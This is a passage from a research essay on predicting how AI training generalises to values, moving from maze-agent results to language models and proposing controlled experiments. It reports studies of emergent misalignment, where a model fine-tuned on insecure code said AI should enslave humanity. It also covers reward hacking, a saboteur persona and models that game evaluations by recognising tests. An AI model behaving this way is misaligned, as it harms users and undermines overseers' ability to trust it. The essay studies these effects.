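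Drift might also explain why the two studies disagree about symmetry, because Andy Liu's team started from base models, which had less acquired character to lose. But the studies also used different traits and very different amounts of data, so this is only a guess.

### Why 0.45 cannot be compared with the maze results

Brown and Young found a rank correlation of 0.79 between the values their method predicted and the agents' Elo scores, or 0.81 after removing each agent's average. Both figures are much higher than 0.45, but they come from an easier task.

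Brown and Young fitted the matrix S to the choices of the same agents, but nobody fitted the persona vectors to the generalisation matrix. S can therefore reflect that crosses attract agents much more than black does, whereas the cosine between two vectors treats every direction in a model's activity as equally easy to learn.

The maze correlation also covers an agent's final preferences, including the easiest one to predict, its preference for the object it trained on. The 0.45 figure covers only changes in values that the model was not trained on. Brown and Young also had a complete list of the objects' features, but nobody has such a list for honest feedback or a preachy tone.

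The maze method's 79% accuracy at identifying the preferred object is even less comparable, because it is a share of correct answers and excludes near-ties. A fair comparison would fit a similarity matrix to the effects of some trained values and use it to predict the effects of others.

### Learning from other models

Under A4, a forecaster may learn from similar AIs that have already been trained. This works well when the training is the same. The generalisation matrices of different models trained with the same method had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, even when one was an Olmo model and the other a Qwen model four times its size. Correlations between DPO and SFT matrices were lower, at 0.58 to 0.69. The average over all pairs was 0.76. Hunter and colleagues also found that the best predictor of spillover from SFT was the result of the same SFT on other models, with a correlation of 0.71.

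The models also represent the values in similar ways. Andy Liu and colleagues used persona vectors to calculate how similar each pair of values was, and the resulting tables had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. This is evidence for A4, though less direct than the agreement between generalisation matrices, because it concerns the models' internal representations rather than the effects of training.

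If models have similar representations, forecasters could use one model's vectors to predict how another will generalise. The team took persona vectors from an Olmo model that was not used in the training experiments and used them to sort values into four groups. Overall, these groups matched the patterns in the generalisation matrices better than two earlier taxonomies did, for both Olmo and Qwen models.

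These results support only a limited form of A4. To predict a new model from an old one, someone must already have trained the old one on the same value. The compared models also trained on the same examples, so some of their agreement may come from quirks in the data. Hunter and colleagues point out that examples never demonstrate exactly one trait. They could not separate the effects of these extra cues from the effects of the models' own properties. Agreement between DPO and SFT might be lower because the two methods used different data.

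A4 also requires forecasts for new sequences of training. In the mazes, parameters fitted to one-stage agents gave useful predictions for two-stage agents. Neither language-model study trained one value after another, but Andy Liu's team trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values at once. They then inserted an answer that violated those values into the conversation as if the model had written it, and asked the model to continue. Models trained on values with similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' descriptions was not significantly related to this robustness. Persona vectors can thus provide some information about untried combinations of values, although this test did not cover which values the model would end up with.

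### Does reading the base model satisfy A3?

Persona vectors come from recording the base model's internal activity. A3 rules out inspecting the finished model, but if a pipeline starts from an existing base model, that model's weights are an input to the pipeline. The predictor therefore satisfies A3 for post-training.

Persona vectors can't predict the effects of the whole training pipeline in advance, because they require a pretrained model, which a developer choosing the pretraining text doesn't have yet. That choice matters, since Tice and colleagues changed how often their models chose misaligned actions by adding about 1% synthetic text. Persona vectors might detect such a difference after pretraining.

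The weaker version of A3 is still useful, because a developer always has the base model before post-training starts. It would be less useful if the developer had to inspect the model again before every stage. The maze simulation avoids these repeated inspections by carrying its variables from one stage to the next.

Some evidence suggests that one inspection could be enough. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B still steered the fully post-trained model towards the same traits. If vectors also transfer between models, a forecaster could take them from an older model without inspecting the new one, which would satisfy even the strict version of A3. But the 0.45 is for vectors from the base model that the team then trained, and vectors from another model might give a lower result.

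### Insecure code and hacked rewards

Anticipating a dangerous side effect of training is a different problem from predicting the average side effects. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers even though the training was simple. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security vulnerabilities. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

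The same effect appeared in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. But it disappeared when the users in the training data deliberately asked for insecure code, as a referee notes in the article's *Peer Review File*. The code was insecure either way, so a forecaster would have to describe both the insecure code and what it implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

Reinforcement learning can have similar results. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Andy Liu and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training a model to hack rewards in a production setting generalises to broad misalignment.

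A reward hack is a proxy, much like the corner in the mouse's maze. But the mouse learned only to go to the corner, while the language model also acquired much broader tendencies that the reward did not require. A forecast based only on what earned the reward would have missed those tendencies.

### Structure found afterwards

The behaviour in these cases still shows regularities, such as the clear effect of a deliberate request. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models questions before narrow fine-tuning and recorded the models' internal activity. This activity explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the answers were after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fitted this relationship to the fine-tuned models' answers and tested it on held-out questions, so it can predict how aligned the answer to a new question will be, but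 not the effect of a new kind of training. The effect on answers to each question also varied with the narrow dataset, so the starting model alone does not determine the result.

In the maze method's similarity table, insecure code and hostility to humans would have a large positive entry, as diamonds and circles do. Brown and Young learned that diamonds and circles were similar by observing trained agents, and researchers learned of the link between insecure code and hostility in much the same way. Discovering such a link after training is compatible with A1 and perhaps A2, but A3 requires a way to find it before training, or at least to infer it from other entries.

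It is also unclear how widely this connection applies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, with more severe misalignment in larger models. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A forecaster would therefore need to know the model's size, the length of training and fine details of the data. All of this information is allowed under A3, but the maze method uses none of it.

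The effect might spread so widely because fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains, because the model infers an intention from the data, or because training favours broad solutions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says that researchers cannot yet test these explanations against each other, partly because the studies use different training set-ups.

Hunter and colleagues turned several theories of this kind into forecasts. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the spillover from SFT without seeing any results, and told it to assume a different theory each time. One theory was that fine-tuning shifts the assistant's persona, and another was that it mostly teaches superficial style. The correlations between predicted and actual spillover ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly beat letting Claude use its own judgement. The models' predictions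 about themselves had a correlation of 0.24, near the low end of that range.

This tests both the theories and Claude's ability to apply them. Still, it suggests that a theory can sound convincing as an explanation of one surprising result without being much help in predicting the next. A forecast based on correlations between human personality traits was about as good, at 0.32, and some of its errors matter for safety. For example, training the models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas human psychology predicts the opposite.

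### Predictable loss and unpredictable values

Supporters of A3 also point to scaling laws. During pretraining, a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power C, roughly following

L = L∞ + aC^(−b),

where L∞ is the lowest loss the model could reach and a and b are constants. Developers can fit this curve to small training runs and predict the loss of a much larger one. If training information predicts loss so well, perhaps it also predicts values.

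Two models could lie on the same scaling curve and make opposite choices in a situation that matters, because loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens and few of them involve such a choice. Suppose one comes up once in every million tokens. If a model's probability of the usual continuation fell from 90% to 10%, its loss on that token would rise by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, but its average loss would rise by only 0.0000022.

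*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the same point more generally. Two predictors can fit the training data equally well and have similar guarantees for new data of the same kind, yet make different predictions on any other kind of data. The mouse that ignored the cheese is a simple example.

Even training curves are harder to predict in reinforcement learning than in pretraining or fine-tuning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of unfinished training runs, where a score of zero means a forecast is no better than assuming the last measured value will not change. Power-law curves scored 0.44 on pretraining and fine-tuning runs but only 0.04 on reinforcement-learning runs, which is indistinguishable from zero. Forecasts that used the average shape of past runs scored 0.73 on pretraining and fine-tuning and 0.06 on reinforcement learning. The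 analogy with scaling laws is therefore weakest for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that most resembles the maze experiments.

Loss may still help predict how strong a side effect will be. In most of the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, misalignment increased steadily as the loss on the narrow training data fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the task equally well while staying much better aligned. Hunter and colleagues similarly found that stronger effects on the intended trait tended to accompany stronger effects on the others, with a correlation of 0.45. But the loss curve does not show which values the training will change or in which direction, and a forecaster would need to know that first.

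## Experiments that would test the transfer

In May 2026 Brown, Young and colleagues were applying latent policy gradients to simple pipelines modelled on character training, which shapes the personality a chat model shows its users. They planned to measure the outcome by making the model choose between values, and they do not appear to have published results since. They also want to test other architectures and algorithms, longer pipelines, and training methods such as DPO and debate. They eventually aim to predict the effects of the pipelines used to train frontier models.

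Going straight from mazes to chat models is the fastest way to find out whether the method works, but a failure would be hard to interpret because so much would have changed at once. A slower series of experiments that changes one thing at a time could show where the maze findings stop holding.

### Character training as a testbed

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training in *Open Character Training*. They trained each of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 11 personas. These included a sarcastic persona, a poetic one, and one that hides sabotage in advice that looks helpful. A "constitution" of about ten first-person statements defines each persona. Training starts with DPO, where a larger model with the constitution in its prompt writes the preferred answers and the model being trained writes the rejected ones without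 the constitution. The model then describes its own character and converses with itself, and is trained with SFT on 12,000 of these transcripts.

To measure preferences, Maiya and colleagues told each model to answer an ordinary request while adopting one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing which. Another model judged which trait it had adopted. They calculated Elo scores for about 150 traits from 25,000 of these judgements. Training a persona raised the scores of related traits and lowered those of opposing ones, a pattern that a table of similarities between features could capture. But 25,000 judgements are only about two per pair of traits, too few to check whether a model's choices fit a single list of scores.

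The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on a "loving" constitution. This is encouraging for A4, because results from one model might help predict results from another, though all three learned from the same teacher. It also suggests that this much training may erase much of what the models had learned earlier, so a test of persistence would need to use less training.

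The pipeline needs two other changes. Both of its stages teach the same persona, so an experimenter would have to train one persona and then a different one. The model also trains on transcripts it wrote itself, so it could carry its first persona into the data for its second. An old value would then persist because the new data contained it, which could not happen in the mazes. Using only the DPO stage at first would reduce this risk.

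*Side Effects of Character Training* uses the same pipeline to build a table with the constitutions used for training on one axis and those used for testing on the other. Such a table covers single-stage training, so two-stage pipelines would still need to be added.

### Changing one thing at a time

The maze agents differ from language models in network, input, starting weights, number of training stages and training objective. Brown and Young have released their code and data, so the natural first step is to repeat each of their pipelines with several seeds. Without these repeats, nobody could distinguish the effect of a new network from ordinary variation between runs.

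The next experiment would replace the convolutional network with a transformer, the architecture of most language models, and keep the pictures, PPO and random starting weights. Eggen (2024), in *A transformer-based deep reinforcement learning approach to spatial navigation*, trained a transformer to navigate a two-dimensional version of the water maze used with rodents. This shows that transformers can learn to navigate, although Eggen's agent used an action-value method rather than PPO. If persistence and inhibition vanished in a transformer trained with PPO, they would probably be products of convolutional networks, and there would be little reason to expect them in language models. If the only change were that colour overtook shape, the theory would still hold, but with different numbers.

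The same small transformer could then be trained on the maze as text. *SERA* (2026) describes a transformer with 3.94 million parameters, slightly fewer than the maze agents have, that learned to solve 17-by-17 mazes written as rows of symbols. It learned first by imitating solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Each object would need one token for its colour and another for its shape, because a network with random weights has no information about words and the encoding determines what two objects have in common. If each object were a single token, a red cross and a red diamond would be unrelated symbols, and no preference for red could carry over from one to the other. If the maze effects disappeared even with separate tokens for colour and shape, they probably depended on how the objects looked.

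The experiment can introduce pretraining only after this step, because a pretrained language model takes text as input. Researchers could train two copies of one small language model on the text mazes, one starting from its pretrained weights and the other from random weights. They should use both real and invented names for the colours and shapes, because real names may carry preferences from pretraining. A red cross, for example, is also the emblem of a humanitarian organisation, and the model that Arghal and colleagues tested went after useless keys that nobody had trained it to collect. If the effects held with invented names but not with real ones, the equations might still work once they included the model's starting preferences. If the effects held with neither, pretraining would have changed how the network learns, which is a more serious problem.

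To test longer pipelines, researchers could fit the equations to agents trained in two stages, then predict the behavior of agents trained in three or four. Training on red diamonds, then black crosses, then red crosses would be especially useful, because the equations predict that the last stage will weaken both red and cross. If the predictions got worse with each added stage, the similarities between features, which the method holds fixed, might be changing during training.

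Studies of published checkpoints have already tested some of this in language models. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They gave each model a moral question and a verdict written as if the model had given it, then had a user push back, and recorded the questions on which the model gave in. After they accounted for how each checkpoint answered without pressure, predicting the finished Tülu 3 8B's pattern from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting it from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Someone who knew only the base model would therefore have missed most of the pattern. But for five Olmo models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, predicting from the base removed between 33% and 94% of the error. How much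 of the base model's pattern survives evidently depends on the kind of training stage.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports a brand preference that was already present in the base models and grew at DPO in three open pipelines. *Where do LLM values come from* scores Olmo 3 7B on 265 values and finds the largest changes during instruction SFT and DPO. Safety-related values rose at SFT and fell at DPO. In a larger Olmo model, however, Nguyen found that a bias towards harmless tasks first appeared at DPO. The difference in model size or in the tests might explain the disagreement, so an experiment should use more than one measure of a value. The data and the method changed together in all these pipelines, so none of them isolates the effect of adding training stages.

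The last step is to mix objectives. Even simple character training does this. Maiya and colleagues' DPO stage adds a penalty for moving away from the original model and a term for imitating the preferred answers. In the mazes, researchers could keep the same goals but replace PPO in the second stage with imitation or with learning from preferred and rejected routes. They could then reward two goals at once. Yang Liu and colleagues have already compared SFT, DPO and GRPO on opinions in language models, and Andy Liu and colleagues trained a model on six values at once. If persistence held under only some methods, the equations would need a separate update rule for each method.

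Even if a finding held at every step, interactions would still be possible. For example, pretraining might matter only in long pipelines. The main experiment therefore has to use a pretrained language model and written choices.

### Twelve targets and 132 histories

Suppose a language model advises a town on small grants. Each grant serves one of three groups (cyclists, gardeners or musicians) and one of four aims (safety, learning, affordability or beauty). This gives 12 target values, such as beauty for cyclists, just as the mazes combine three colours with four shapes. The subject is deliberately dull so that models are unlikely to refuse the questions or start with extreme preferences.

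In each training stage, the model chooses between a grant that fits the target and one with none of the listed features, such as repainting the town hall. It earns a reward for choosing the target. The group and the aim predict the reward equally well, as colour and shape did in the mazes. The untrained model should pick the unrelated grants about as often as the targets. Otherwise training might have little effect, as when Clay and colleagues rewarded a film quotation that some models almost never produced.

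There are 12 one-stage pipelines and 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of different targets. In 36 of these pairs the two targets share a group, in 24 they share an aim, and in 72 they share neither. With five seeds, the experiment needs 60 first-stage runs and 660 second-stage runs.

The test adds a fourth group (swimmers) and two more aims (privacy and companionship), for 24 kinds of grant and 276 pairs. A model trained on beauty for cyclists and then safety for gardeners might have to choose between beauty for musicians and safety for swimmers. It could also choose an unrelated grant, which corresponds to reaching neither object in the maze. Grants that share a group or an aim are as easy to compare as any others, which is an advantage over natural values. Andy Liu and colleagues dropped pairs of values with very similar descriptions because conflicts between them are hard to write.

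The analysis would use the maze study's comparisons: predictions from the last stage only, from the stages without their order, and from equal probabilities, plus a lower bound from scores fitted to each model's own choices. A pretrained model requires two more comparisons. The first uses the model's scores before any of this training, because a useful forecast must beat the prediction that nothing will change. The second uses the scores of another copy trained with the same pipeline and a different seed, to show how much error would remain however well the pipeline was described. The pretrained model's starting scores would also replace the single starting value that all maze features share.

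To test A4, researchers could fit the equations to one-stage models and predict the two-stage ones. They could also leave out every pipeline that contains a given target, which removes 22 of the 132 pairs, and predict those from the rest. If the target were beauty for cyclists, for example, the equations would have to predict its effect from other grants for cyclists and other grants for beauty.

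### What a hundred choices can show

If a model chooses one grant with probability p, the standard error of its observed share over n independent choices is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 choices, this is at most 0.05, so the 95% interval extends at most about ten percentage points either side. That is enough to tell a clear preference from indifference. With 100 choices per model, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models whose shares are near 50% requires a true difference of about 20 points.

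The test cannot measure how often a model makes rare choices. If a model never picks an option in 100 attempts, the true probability could still be as high as 3%. The test could not distinguish a model that makes a dangerous choice once in 50 attempts from one that makes it once in 10,000, although that difference could matter enormously after release.

The choices also have to be independent. Suppose the 100 questions use ten wordings, ten times each, and answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 answers then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.096. Nguyen had this problem with 400 prompts built from only 20 tasks, and calculated the standard errors by task. Giving each of the 100 questions its own wording would be better.

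Asking each copy more questions cannot make up for training copies from too few seeds. If the choice probability varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over five copies, each asked 100 questions, has a standard error of 0.071. Asking each copy 1,000 questions lowers this only to 0.067, while training ten copies and asking each 100 questions lowers it to 0.05. Variation between runs could well be this large. In a discussion of *A list of research directions in character training*, one commenter worries that reinforcement learning reinforces whichever rewarding behaviour a model finds first, so repeated runs could produce models that behave differently.

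### Shared features, order and complexity

The same runs would also test inhibition. Before training on beauty for cyclists, some models would train on safety for cyclists and others on safety for gardeners. If a shared feature inhibits learning, the first group should value beauty less than the second. Both groups would have had the same amount of training, so a general loss of plasticity could not explain the difference.

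To test the proposed mechanism, researchers could add a condition in which the second stage offers safety for cyclists as an unrewarded alternative to beauty for cyclists. A preference for cyclists would no longer be enough to earn the reward, so the model would have to learn about beauty and the inhibition should shrink. If the inhibition did not shrink, the explanation that it occurs because the old preference already earns the reward would be wrong.

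Testing the effect of order is just as simple, because the 132 pipelines form 66 pairs that use the same two targets in opposite orders. The maze equations predict order effects mainly in the 30 pairs whose targets share a feature. If models favored the later target in all 66 pairs, ordinary forgetting would be a better explanation. Some order effects seem likely, since *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with equal accuracy but different earlier training responded very differently to later reinforcement learning. That result concerns skills, though, and comes from changing the training method rather than the goal.

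Tracking the local learning coefficient requires a training task with a simple solution that is nearly good enough. In 80% of the training choices, the alternative to a beauty grant for cyclists would differ in both aim and group. In another 10%, it would be a grant for cyclists with a different aim, and in the last 10%, it would be a beauty grant for another group. A model that used only the group or only the aim would have to guess in 10% of the choices, so its regret would be 0.05. A model that used both features would have no regret. The theory predicts that the model will rely on one feature for a period and then switch to using both, and that the coefficient will rise at the switch.

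With one-word answers, researchers could calculate regret exactly, as Elliott and colleagues did in their grid, because the model's probabilities give its expected reward for each question. They should estimate the coefficient from the same set of questions at every checkpoint, and use the model's behaviour to identify the switch before looking at the estimates. They should also leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the theorem does not cover it.

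A pretrained model might use both features from the start. The theory would then predict little about such training, but this result would not contradict it. A clear switch with no rise in the coefficient would be a failure of the theory, provided an earlier check had shown that the estimator's random changes to the weights barely altered the model's answers.

### Deciding in advance what would count

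With so many comparisons, some will probably favour the maze theory by chance, so researchers should choose their criteria before training the models. In the table below, an effect is the number of percentage points by which a choice shifts from 50–50. The thresholds are matters of judgement.

| What might transfer | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| The phenomena | Persistence and inhibition each average at least 10 points | The 95% interval for either effect lies within 5 points of zero |
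| The form of the equations | Equations fitted to one-stage models predict two-stage models better than the last-stage version, and close at least half the gap between the starting scores and the lower bound | They do no better than the starting scores or the last-stage version |
| The numbers, between similar language models | Parameters from one model family predict another almost as well as its own | They do no better than the second family's starting scores |

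Some of these phenomena could transfer to large language models without the others. If old values persisted but shared features did not inhibit new ones, developers would still have reason to worry about early training, but the projection account would lose much of its support.

The version that ignores order did almost as well as the full method in the mazes, so a tie between them across all 132 pairs would not be very informative. The full method should do better on the 60 pairs with a shared feature, and a tie there would be evidence against the part of the equations that accounts for order.

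Showing that an effect is absent takes more data than detecting a large one. If the 60 first-stage models are the only independent observations and copies vary as in the earlier example, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of eight points. But its 95% interval would extend 5.7 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would not meet the criterion for rejection. Ten seeds would narrow the interval to four points on either side.

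A positive result on town grants would also not show that the equations work for honesty or willingness to deceive. Models start with stronger preferences about those values, and the relevant features are less obvious, so they should be tested in a second round.

### Other explanations for a change in choices

A first-stage preference may fade because any further training disturbs it. To measure this effect, the experiment should include models whose second stage trains them on choices between unrelated grants, with as many updates as the others. The maze explanation of persistence applies only to the change that the second target causes beyond this general drift.

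Training can also damage a model's abilities. Training Llama on Maiya and colleagues' saboteur persona lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because the persona's constitution calls for subtly wrong answers. A short comprehension test would show whether a model can still tell which group and aim each grant serves.

Refusal can make many values appear to change together. *Where do LLM values come from* found that many models' value rankings correlated strongly with how often each value called for refusing a request. Even on new questions designed not to prompt refusals, changes in value scores correlated somewhat with the old refusal measure. Forecasts of those changes from the training data were better than chance, but they may have detected little more than a shift towards or away from refusing. The grant experiment should therefore count refusals separately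 from choices of an unrelated grant.

Wording is harder to control. Maiya and colleagues asked models to choose the trait they would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like them, or one at random. The random version is a useful control because a preference that still appears there is probably a habit, not an attempt to follow the question. The method of reading the answer can matter too. *How Language Models Learn Taste* compares sampled picks with the model's own probabilities. The two methods agreed within a few points almost everywhere, but for Olmo 3 7B after DPO, one gave 36% and the other 51%. Reasoning before answering may also change the result, since the models that Yang Liu and colleagues trained exaggerated the mixture of opinions in their data much less when they reasoned first.

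A capable model might recognise a forced choice as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Part of the evaluation should therefore place the same choice inside ordinary work, such as drafting a budget for the town council. Nguyen's coin-flip prompts offer an indirect check because they contain no question about the model's preference. If the forced choices and the indirect measures disagreed, the equations might predict only how the model behaves when questioned.

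### Cost and available checkpoints

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and testing takes about two. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters and each stage uses 10,000 prompts of 150 tokens, with a fourfold allowance for PPO's extra work. One run and its 27,600 test choices would then take about half an hour on a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second. All 720 runs would take about 350 processor-hours, or several times that with failed runs and other overheads, compared with roughly a million processor-hours for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

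Full character training would take far more compute, because every model writes its own transcripts. At 12,000 transcripts for each of 132 pipelines, a single seed would require nearly 1.6 million. It makes sense to run all the pipelines with one-word answers and use character training for a smaller number where the equations make distinctive predictions.

Model size is another reason to save money on the main experiment. Another commenter on the list of research directions doubts that results on such conceptual behaviour from a 7-billion-parameter model would extend to frontier models, and suggests finding a clear effect in large models before checking whether small ones reproduce it. A few dozen runs at 32 billion parameters, using pairs with the largest predicted effects, would be a reasonable start.

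Open checkpoints allow some tests without new training. Olmo 3 has public checkpoints from pretraining and from each stage of its Instruct and Think pipelines, along with the versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. Tülu 3 has separate SFT, DPO and final models. Huang and Cai's collection also includes Apertus, SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon, and 504 of its 741 checkpoints come from pretraining. Maiya and colleagues released their character-trained models and training data for all 11 personas, but they merged the weight changes from the two training stages, so getting the model between stages would require retraining it.

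These collections contain too few distinct histories to fit the equations, and their developers did not vary one stage at a time. The collections are better suited to a final check. Researchers could fit the equations to controlled runs, publish a forecast for the next open model based on its training recipe, and compare the forecast with the model's checkpoints when they appear.
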